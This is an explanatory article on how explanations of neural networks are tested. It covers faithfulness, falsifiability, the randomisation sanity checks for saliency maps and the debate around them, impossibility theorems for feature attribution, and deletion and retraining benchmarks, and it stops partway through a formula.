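# Scientific standards for explanations of deep learning models

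## What explanations of neural networks claim and how such claims can fail

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. No programmer writes down the rules it follows. An explanation of a network is a claim about why it gives a certain output or what one of its parts does. The claim may take the form of a picture, a sentence, a number or a diagram. Researchers call the field that produces such claims interpretability or explainability.

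Explanations are useful partly because a highly accurate model can still rely on a bad rule. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) retells a well-known case in which neural networks outperformed traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training records, patients with asthma died less often than others, but only because doctors, knowing the danger, treated them faster and more intensively. A hospital that used such a model to decide who could wait might have made asthmatic patients wait. Measuring accuracy on held-out records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since those records contain the same pattern.

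### One small network and the kinds of explanation

A network consists of units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and outputs one number, its activation. Training sets the weights. Consider a network whose input is just two pixels, a left one with brightness L and a right one with brightness R, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Unit A gives the left pixel a weight of +1 and the right pixel a weight of −1, and it outputs the sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Unit B has the two weights the other way round. The network's output is the two activations added together:

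A = max(0, L − R), B = max(0, R − L), output = A + B.

With L = 0.9 and R = 0.2, unit A outputs 0.7, unit B outputs 0, and the network outputs 0.7. If the two pixel values are swapped, B outputs 0.7 instead of A, and the network's output is still 0.7. If the pixels are equally bright, the output is zero. The network therefore measures the contrast between the pixels, regardless of which is brighter. Useful networks chain together a very large number of such steps, which Camburu gives as the reason they are hard to explain in terms a person can follow.

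Some explanations concern a single output. For images, these are usually saliency maps, which are heat maps that mark the parts of one input said to matter most. A common way to make one is to compute how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For the input above, this gives +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right, which is correct but holds only for nearby inputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that changing one pixel can produce a very different map. This can happen in the small network. At L = 0.51 and R = 0.50 the values are +1 and −1, but darkening the left pixel to 0.49 changes them to −1 and +1.

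Other explanations describe one part of a network, such as "unit A is active when the left pixel is the brighter one". Researchers often support such claims by showing the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, or a feature visualisation, which is a synthetic image optimised to activate it strongly. They can also try ablation, which is switching the unit off. Switching off A reduces the output for the first input from 0.7 to 0 but does not change the output for the swapped input.

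Explanations of a whole mechanism describe how its parts combine (here, A and B each measure the difference in one direction and the output adds them). In a large network, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) makes a related distinction between local and global interpretability. Someone whose loan application was rejected needs the reasons for that decision (local), whereas a scientist or an auditor looking for bias needs to know the general patterns (global).

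### Faithfulness and plausibility

A simple explanation can fit the observed examples and still be wrong. The small network outputs 0.7 for the pixels 0.9 and 0.2, and again for 0.8 and 0.1. Someone who saw only these two examples might conclude that it detects a bright left pixel. But the network outputs zero when both pixels are bright, and 0.7 when the left pixel is dark and the right one is bright.

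*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual reasons. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

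Explanations in fluent prose are especially likely to misdescribe how a network reached its answer. Developers can train a network to produce text that resembles human justifications, but nothing in that training ties the text to the computation behind the answer. Camburu found that a network trained to justify its own answers could give contradictory justifications, for example that a photograph shows a dog and that the same photograph shows none. Either the justifications did not reflect how the network decided, or the network had learned a flawed way of deciding.

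Testing whether people do better with an explanation than without it cannot show that the explanation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

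A test of faithfulness therefore has to look at the network. But what should it look for, given that no one has a list of the network's true reasons to compare against? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and the reverse;
- on similar inputs, a model gives similar outputs only if its reasoning is similar, and the reverse;
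- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The two-pixel network breaks all three. A different network could compute 2A − L + R, which equals A + B for every pair of pixels, and do without unit B altogether. The inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) are nearly identical and give the same output, yet a different unit produces it in each case. And whether brightening the left pixel raises or lowers the output depends on the right pixel. (Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumptions either; they say it is nearly impossible to satisfy them fully.)

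Camburu shows that a single prediction often has more than one true explanation in terms of input features. For example, if either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a model to rate a film review as positive, and the review contains both, then either word is a defensible explanation of the rating.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn", because an explanation simplifies and so must go wrong on some inputs. They propose that researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and over what range of inputs. Researchers have been slow to agree on how to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and the conclusions drawn from them can vary between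 tasks and models.

### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) wanted a criterion that would separate scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*), and he proposed falsifiability. As the reference article *Falsifiability* explains, a hypothesis implies a prediction that someone can check. If the prediction is false, so is the hypothesis, since a true statement cannot imply a false one. If the prediction comes true, the hypothesis has passed one test and may fail the next. "The network detects a bright left pixel" is falsifiable because it implies a high output for two bright pixels, and a single trial refutes it.

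Many claims about networks are hard to test because they are vague. For example, if someone claims that "unit 217 is important for recognising dogs" and switching the unit off changes little, they can reply that it is important in some other way. A testable version of the claim is that switching off unit 217 will lower accuracy on dog photographs by at least five percentage points, and by more than switching off any of 100 units drawn at random from the same layer. A drop of two points would count against this version, and so would a drop of six points if switching off one of the random units caused a drop of eight.

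Stating an amount in advance also partly addresses a complaint by Jacovi and Goldberg, who think it unproductive to keep refuting explanation methods with single counterexamples, since every approximation has some. Isolated exceptions don't refute a claim about the size of an effect, or about nine images in ten, but other evidence still can.

Such tests need a comparison, either a control or a baseline, and the two are easily confused. A control is a case where the thing claimed is known to be absent. A network with random weights has learned nothing about dogs, so if a method finds "dog units" there as readily as in a trained network, its findings are not evidence of what training produced. A baseline is a simpler method that a new one must beat to be worth using. If the average colour of a photograph predicts "dog" as well as unit 217 does, the unit is a poor dog detector, even if no random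 network contains a unit that does as well.

### The argument of Leavitt and Morcos

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) apply Popper's criterion of falsifiability to the whole field. They argue that interpretability relies too much on intuition and that this has, in some cases, led to illusory progress. In their view, researchers too often fail to check that a method faithfully represents the model it is applied to, and that the individual examples they show faithfully represent the phenomenon being illustrated. Either assumption can fail on its own. A heat map might trace the outlines in a photograph no matter which network it is supposed to describe. Or the map might be accurate for that photograph but unrepresentative, because the researcher chose the only one of a thousand photographs that produced a tidy map.

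They use the Gaussian, or normal, distribution to illustrate how intuition can mislead. In many dimensions, most samples from a standard Gaussian lie far from the centre. One might expect them to lie near it because they do in one and two dimensions. In one dimension, the distribution is a bell curve that peaks at zero, with about two thirds of samples within 1 of the peak. In two dimensions, it is a round hill, again with most samples near the middle.

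Almost all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell around its centre, like a soap bubble. In 10,000 dimensions, the case Morcos and Leavitt (2021) used in a talk, a sample is a list of 10,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of their squares. Each square averages 1 and has a variance of 2, so the sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 141. The distance itself is therefore about 100, with a standard deviation of about 141 / (2 × 100) ≈ 0.7. More than 99 samples in 100 lie between 98 and 102 from the centre, and a bound in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh puts the chance of a distance above 105 at less than four in a million. The density is still highest at the centre, but very little volume lies near it. A ball of radius 50 has only 1/2^10,000 of the volume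 of a ball of radius 100.

This applies to explanations of neural networks because the activations of a layer with thousands of units are also a point in thousands of dimensions. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to Gaussian noise, meaning images that look like television static. A method that searches for the unit's ideal input may return the centre of the distribution, which is a plain grey square. The square correctly solves the optimisation problem but looks nothing like the images that activate the unit in practice.

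Morcos and Leavitt, in the workshop version of the paper, list five impediments that help explain why such errors get through. The main one is the lack of clear, falsifiable hypotheses that state which results would count for or against a claim. The second is the appeal of visualisation, since a striking picture gives a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. That feeling contributes to the third, which is building on unverified methods, for instance by assuming that a property of a single neuron matters to what the network does. The fourth is the lack of quantification. A person can look through a few dozen pictures, but a claim about networks has to hold across many models, datasets and training settings. Finally, many methods are meant to inform people, but many studies never test them on people in a controlled experiment.

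This last demand seems to conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter, which helps its users but is unfaithful by design. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers test usefulness and faithfulness separately. An experiment on people can establish that an explanation is useful, but an experiment on the network is needed to establish whether the explanation is true of it.

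Researchers who quantify their claims can still deceive themselves. Leavitt and Morcos borrow the term "researcher degrees of freedom" from psychology for the choices that remain open during a study, such as when to stop collecting data, what to exclude and which conditions to compare. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated studies of effects that did not exist, using the usual significance threshold, which should produce a false positive 5% of the time. Freedom to choose between two outcome measures, or their average, raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding flexibility about sample size, control variables and which conditions to report raised it to 61%. To illustrate the problem, they also ran a real experiment with 20 students and obtained a statistically significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year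 and a half younger.

Someone explaining a network has at least as much freedom, since they can choose the layer, the unit, the images, the amount of smoothing and the colour scale. Researchers can also cherry-pick examples, perhaps unintentionally, by showing the cases that fit and leaving out the rest. If each of 100 units independently has a 5% chance of looking meaningful by luck, the chance that at least one does is above 99%, and that unit could end up as a figure in a paper. Leavitt and Morcos compare looking through visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which viewers tend to see their own preconceptions in inkblots. The workshop version of their paper opens with Popper's similar warning that "if we are uncritical we shall always find what we want".

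Lipton had made a similar complaint in 2016, arguing that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and that claims about it therefore had a "quasi-scientific" character. He asked that papers fix a specific definition and, for explanations made after training, state a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that evaluation largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of more formal testing, with and without human subjects. Leavitt and Morcos cite both papers but say they are less concerned with definitions than with everyday research practice. Their position paper takes its evidence from two families of methods already known to have problems, saliency maps and studies of single neurons. This evidence shows that the faults are real and have misled people, but not how common they are in the rest of the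 field.

The paper still considers intuition essential for building understanding, and holds that, all else being equal, an intuitive method is strictly preferable to an unintuitive one. A heat map or a feature visualisation does not have to prove anything if it suggests a hypothesis that another method can test. To show how this might work, the paper takes one claim about neurons through four drafts, from hopelessly vague to testable. It asks researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive something feels, and so to check most carefully the pictures that seem to need no checking.

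## Saliency maps compared between trained and randomised networks

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Researchers can check this with a random-weight control, in which they replace the trained weights with random ones, make the map again for the same image, and compare the two maps.

### Making the maps

The simplest map, the kind in the two-pixel example, shows the gradient, or how fast the output changes with each pixel. If S(x) is the score a network gives to one class for an image x, the value of the map at pixel i is

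Eᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ.

A computer finds all these values in one backward pass, starting at the output and multiplying together the effects of successive layers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with two inputs that is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, so the gradient map is (+1, −1). A common variant multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input value, which gives (+3, −1).

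Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the input with a reference input x′, usually an all-black image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. Between (0, 0) and (3, 1), the small network outputs zero for the first half of the line and has gradient (+1, −1) for the second half. The averages are +½ and −½, so the map is (+1.5, −0.5). These values add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs at the two ends. This property is called completeness.

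Guided backpropagation uses the same backward pass as the gradient, except that it sets negative values to zero at each max(0, ·) unit. In the example, x₁ keeps its +1 and x₂ gets 0. The resulting pictures look cleaner than those from plain gradients.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image one pattern occurs. It weights every grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and keeps the positive part. The result is a blurry patch, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this patch by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. (SmoothGrad, which also appears below, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.)

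### The 2018 randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared such maps in two tests. In the parameter test, they reinitialised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until the whole network was random. At each step they made a new map and measured its similarity to the original. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in the others. They randomised Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also used smaller networks that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

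For the data test, a new network was trained on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. It did no better than guessing on new images. A saliency map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot reflect any relation between images and their correct labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" included an edge detector as a control. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image and uses no network or training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

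Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways rather than judging it by eye. Two were rank correlations, which measure whether two maps rank pixels by importance in the same order. One included the plus and minus signs and the other ignored them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The fourth measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of local edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 images with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

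Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, but Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map of an X-ray was virtually the same as for a network with completely random weights. The guided maps changed somewhat when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

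Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing, and their measures did not always agree. By SSIM, the Grad-CAM maps of Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the guided methods did, so the conclusion that Grad-CAM passed depends on the other evidence. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. However, the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

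The split arises because both methods multiply something by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gradients are random numbers, first 0.4, −0.7, −0.3, 0.8 and then −0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9. The products are 0, 0, −0.3, 0.8 and 0, 0, 0.6, 0.9. The two sets of gradients are unrelated, yet both maps leave the background blank and highlight the same two pixels. The only obvious difference is the sign of the third pixel, which a map of absolute values would not show.

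Saliency maps can also show edges when the gradient is not multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one layer that applies the same 3 × 3 filter across the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. In a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the map is flat. At the border of a wing the pattern changes, so the map shows a line, even when the filter is random.

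Someone who asks why a network answered "bird" expects the explanation to mark the bird, so a saliency map that outlines the bird looks right to them, even if an edge detector drew it. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias. Viewers can't notice the error by studying the map more closely, because the outline accurately describes the photograph.

### Requirements and constructed counterexamples

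Another way to test a method is to state a property that every good map should have and then build a network for which the method's map lacks it. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach because they could not tell from experiments whether an odd result came from the altered data, a faulty network or the attribution method.

Under their sensitivity requirement, if an input and a reference differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero value. Gradients violate this for the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated gradients gives x a value of 1, the full change in output. Guided backpropagation violates the requirement on the two-input network above, where changing the input from (3, 0) to (3, 1) lowers the output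 from 2 to 1 but x₂ still receives a value of 0.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same maps. The constructed example pairs f with

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

The two functions always agree, because when x₁ is below 1 both output zero. DeepLift, a method that passes differences from a reference back through each layer, gives (1.5, −0.5) for f at the input (3, 1) but (2, −1) for g. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The difference between DeepLift's two results is an error if the map should explain the function from inputs to outputs. But networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms, as the two-pixel network and its rewritten version did, and maps from a method that satisfies implementation invariance cannot show which mechanism a network uses.

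Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the requirement that saliency maps be invariant to a shift of the input. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of the MNIST digits and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. For a single unit that computes 2x, an input of 0.5 gives 1. After the shift, the input is −0.5 and the unit computes 2x + 2, which again gives 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient × input changes from +1 to −1 even though the network behaves the same way.

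Integrated gradients passed with an all-black reference image but failed with an all-zero one, because zero no longer means black after the shift. Kindermans and colleagues then used a shift that differed from pixel to pixel, computed from a hand-drawn cat. The network classified the digits exactly as before, but the map for a digit showed a cat. The black reference failed here too. If they had also added the cat to the reference image, integrated gradients would have returned the original map, because the formula uses only the difference between input and reference. The example is therefore stronger evidence against a careless choice of reference than against the method, though nobody has a general rule for choosing a good one.

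The table sets these results beside those of the parameter test.

| Method | Random weights | Sensitivity | Input shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Fails | Passes |
| Gradient × input | Signs change, outline stays | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Passes | Depends on the reference |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays the same | Fails | Passes |

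Guided backpropagation passes the shift test, but an edge detector would also pass when the shift is the same for every pixel, because edge detectors respond only to differences in brightness.

### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can determine the outcome. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A random network may respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else, and the trained network should respond to it too. If both do, their maps agree because each correctly highlights the digit.

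They therefore built tasks in which the right map differs from the one a random network would produce. In one, each image joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from a certain group of classes. After training, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso, whereas for a random network it marked both halves. In another task, the network had to name either a digit or a shape drawn beside it, and the maps marked whichever one it had to name. Plain gradients did equally well.

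The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation maps sometimes depend on the network. It does not resolve the problem with the maps from the original experiment. If a trained and a random network give the same map of a digit, the map cannot show what training added, even if it marks the right pixels.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the measurements. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

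(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If one map is noise, its covariance with the other is about zero, and so is the factor. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh static every time would thus get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep networks have statistics resembling noise, so some of their good result may come from the noise and not from the weights. Signs matter too. Binder and colleagues point to a reply by Sundararajan and Taly in which integrated gradients passes once the comparison keeps the signs.

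Similarity scores can also err in the opposite direction. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, although the overlap between its most important tenth of patches before and after was 0.109, against 0.10 by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) covers LIME and KernelSHAP, which assign importance to whole regions of similar pixels. After full randomisation, their HOG similarity was still about 0.86, while the rank correlation was low. The regions come from the image alone, so their borders appear in every map. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tests a weather-forecasting network, sensibly controls for this by comparing the maps of the trained and randomised networks with the input data as well as with each other.

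Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them cannot make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, part of the computation bypasses the randomised weights. Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. They prove that if every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of equal size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive total. The maps in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) fit this account, since the shape of a sea lion faded before its edges did, and the layers that detect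 edges were randomised last.

This complaint has less force against the results for fully random networks, such as the bone X-ray, where no trained layers remain. Still, it undermines the idea that the method whose maps change fastest is the best. Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured the drop in the network's score. On this test, guided backpropagation beat gradients and integrated gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer. Binder and several co-authors had helped to develop LRP, which did poorly under randomisation, but their point about noise is a theorem that anyone can check. They accept the principle behind the 2018 tests and recommend using them only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods.

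Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the parameter test. Their "smooth" version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, so that a method gains less from noise. Their "efficient" version drops similarity altogether. It measures the entropy ξ of a map, which is high when the map's values are spread evenly over many levels, and computes

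(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

The idea is that the map of a fully random network should be more disordered than that of a trained one. Averaging hurt gradient-based methods most, as Binder and colleagues would predict. It also narrowed the widest SSIM gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, reversing one of the best-known results of 2018.

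That reversal is hard to interpret because the new rankings have problems of their own. Hedström and colleagues included maps of random numbers, which should rank last, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a version of LRP ranked slightly below them. The revised tests usually beat the original on a reliability score from 0 to 1, which combines resistance to small disturbances with reaction to large ones, but they scored only between about 0.53 and 0.74. The maps from all ten real methods changed to some degree under randomisation, so every method passes if any change is enough.

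A failed test is therefore still informative about the setting where it occurs. If a map stays the same when the weights are randomised, and the comparison keeps the map's signs and uses a measure that can detect a difference, the map is unsuitable for finding out what the network learned from its data. It may still reflect something about the architecture or the photograph. A method that fails on one task may not fail on another, as the espresso example shows.

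Passing a randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A method that produces new random noise on every run would pass, so a researcher should at least run the method twice on the same network and check that the map stays the same. Even a stable map that depends on the weights may misrepresent how the network reaches its output. Recent papers mostly interpret the tests in this limited way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls them necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the parameter test as a complementary diagnostic while citing the objections of Binder and colleagues.

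### What attributions cannot guarantee

Even if a method satisfied every sensible requirement and passed every randomisation test, its values might not reliably predict what happens when an input changes. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for a large class of methods, a user cannot rely on the values for such predictions without knowing more about the network.

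An example with one feature shows why. Let x be an applicant's credit score, rescaled so that the applicant has x = 1 and the reference is x = 0, and let the output be the chance of getting a loan. The first model computes 0.5x. The second computes 1.5x up to x = 0.5 and 1 − 0.5x beyond that. Both output 0 at the reference and 0.5 for this applicant. A complete method has to divide the difference of 0.5 among the features, so with only one feature it must attribute all 0.5 to the credit score in both models. Yet a slightly higher score would raise the applicant's chance of a loan under the first model and lower it under the second.

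The theorem extends this to many features. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, which here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the value it would get alone. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over the different orders in which one could add the features. The remaining assumptions are mild:

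- the feature can vary continuously around the input in question, and at least some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about;
- the possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as networks of max(0, ·) units can be.

For any two behaviours near the input, such as "rises" and "falls", or "reacts to this feature" and "ignores it", there are two models, one with each behaviour, that receive the same attribution. A user who sees only the attribution must respond to both models identically. Whatever rule the user follows, its guaranteed rate of correct detections cannot exceed its worst-case rate of false alarms, which is no better than tossing a coin. In particular, a positive value does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, and a value of zero does not imply that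 the feature can be ignored.

This result concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on the models in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about whether a large highlighted region matters, although a version of the theorem also covers groups of features.

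*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If income and house price carry nearly the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so a ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about at least one. Leaving some pairs of features unranked avoids this conflict.

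The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues leave several kinds of inference intact. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour. For small enough changes, the plain gradient is reliable, and in the loan example it gives +0.5 for one model and −0.5 for the other. (The same gradient fails the sensitivity requirement, which concerns the whole distance from the reference. The two results answer different questions.)

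Users can also change the feature themselves and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show how many runs suffice if the output cannot change faster than a known rate L. To detect whether changing one feature by up to δ can change the output by ε, they try n random values. The procedure never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

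For L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a detection rate of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Checking ten pixels of a watermark together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

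## Heat maps tested by removing or altering what they highlight

A saliency map may depend on a network's weights and still mark pixels that the network hardly uses. Researchers check for this by removing the marked pixels and measuring how far the output falls. They turn the result into a faithfulness score and use it to rank explanation methods, which only makes sense if the score is reliable.

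### A deletion curve worked by hand

Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 that a photograph shows a dog, and the photograph consists of four patches: head, body, grass and sky. Painting the head grey lowers the probability by 0.5, the body by 0.2 and the grass by 0.1. Painting the sky makes no difference, and the effects are additive. If a heat map ranks the patches in this order, painting them grey one after another lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, where it stays after the sky is painted.

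A common summary of such a curve, which Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, put to the test, is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₁ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)].

Here L is the number of deletion steps and f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the output after k of them. Researchers average the score over many images. For the dog, the score is (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.56. The reverse ranking scores 0.24, and the average over all possible rankings is 0.40. Even the best ranking scores below 1, because the output can fall by only 0.8.

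The deletion score averages the outputs instead of the drops (0.34 for the dog), so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a blank image and restores the most important patches first. The outputs are then 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.66. If the blank image is the same grey used for deletion, this produces the same images as deleting the least important patches first, but in reverse order. For text, comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the highlighted words are deleted, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain.

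Completeness can also serve as a score, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that it does not test methods that have this property by design, because they always pass.

### Damaged images and retraining

When part of a photograph is replaced with a grey patch, a network's output may fall just because the network was trained on ordinary photographs, which have no such patches. The dog example ignores this possibility by assuming that the network treats the patch as empty.

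Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

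Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks for every test. It ranks the pixels of each training and test image by claimed importance, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch on the result. The further the new networks' accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, along with two baselines that don't use the network, a random ranking and an edge detector.

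The table gives the accuracy after removal of the top 90% of pixels, for photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and food (Food-101).

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad (gradient) | 65.0% | 83.1% |
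| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Hooker and colleagues found that removing the pixels three well-known methods ranked as most important reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% were removed. This was partly because the methods ranked pixels with large negative values last, although the network may depend on them heavily. When the values were squared before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random.

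SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than that. Both start from the heat maps of 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps' values and averages them, while VarGrad takes the variance of the original values across the maps. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this helped so much, but they noticed both methods tended to remove whole objects.

One objection is that the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. The second possibility is a serious problem because a correct map can then get a poor score. For example, if a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful" and a model uses only "superb",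 a map that marks "superb" is correct. But a model retrained without that word can learn to use "wonderful" instead.

The artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has the same problem. Each example has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

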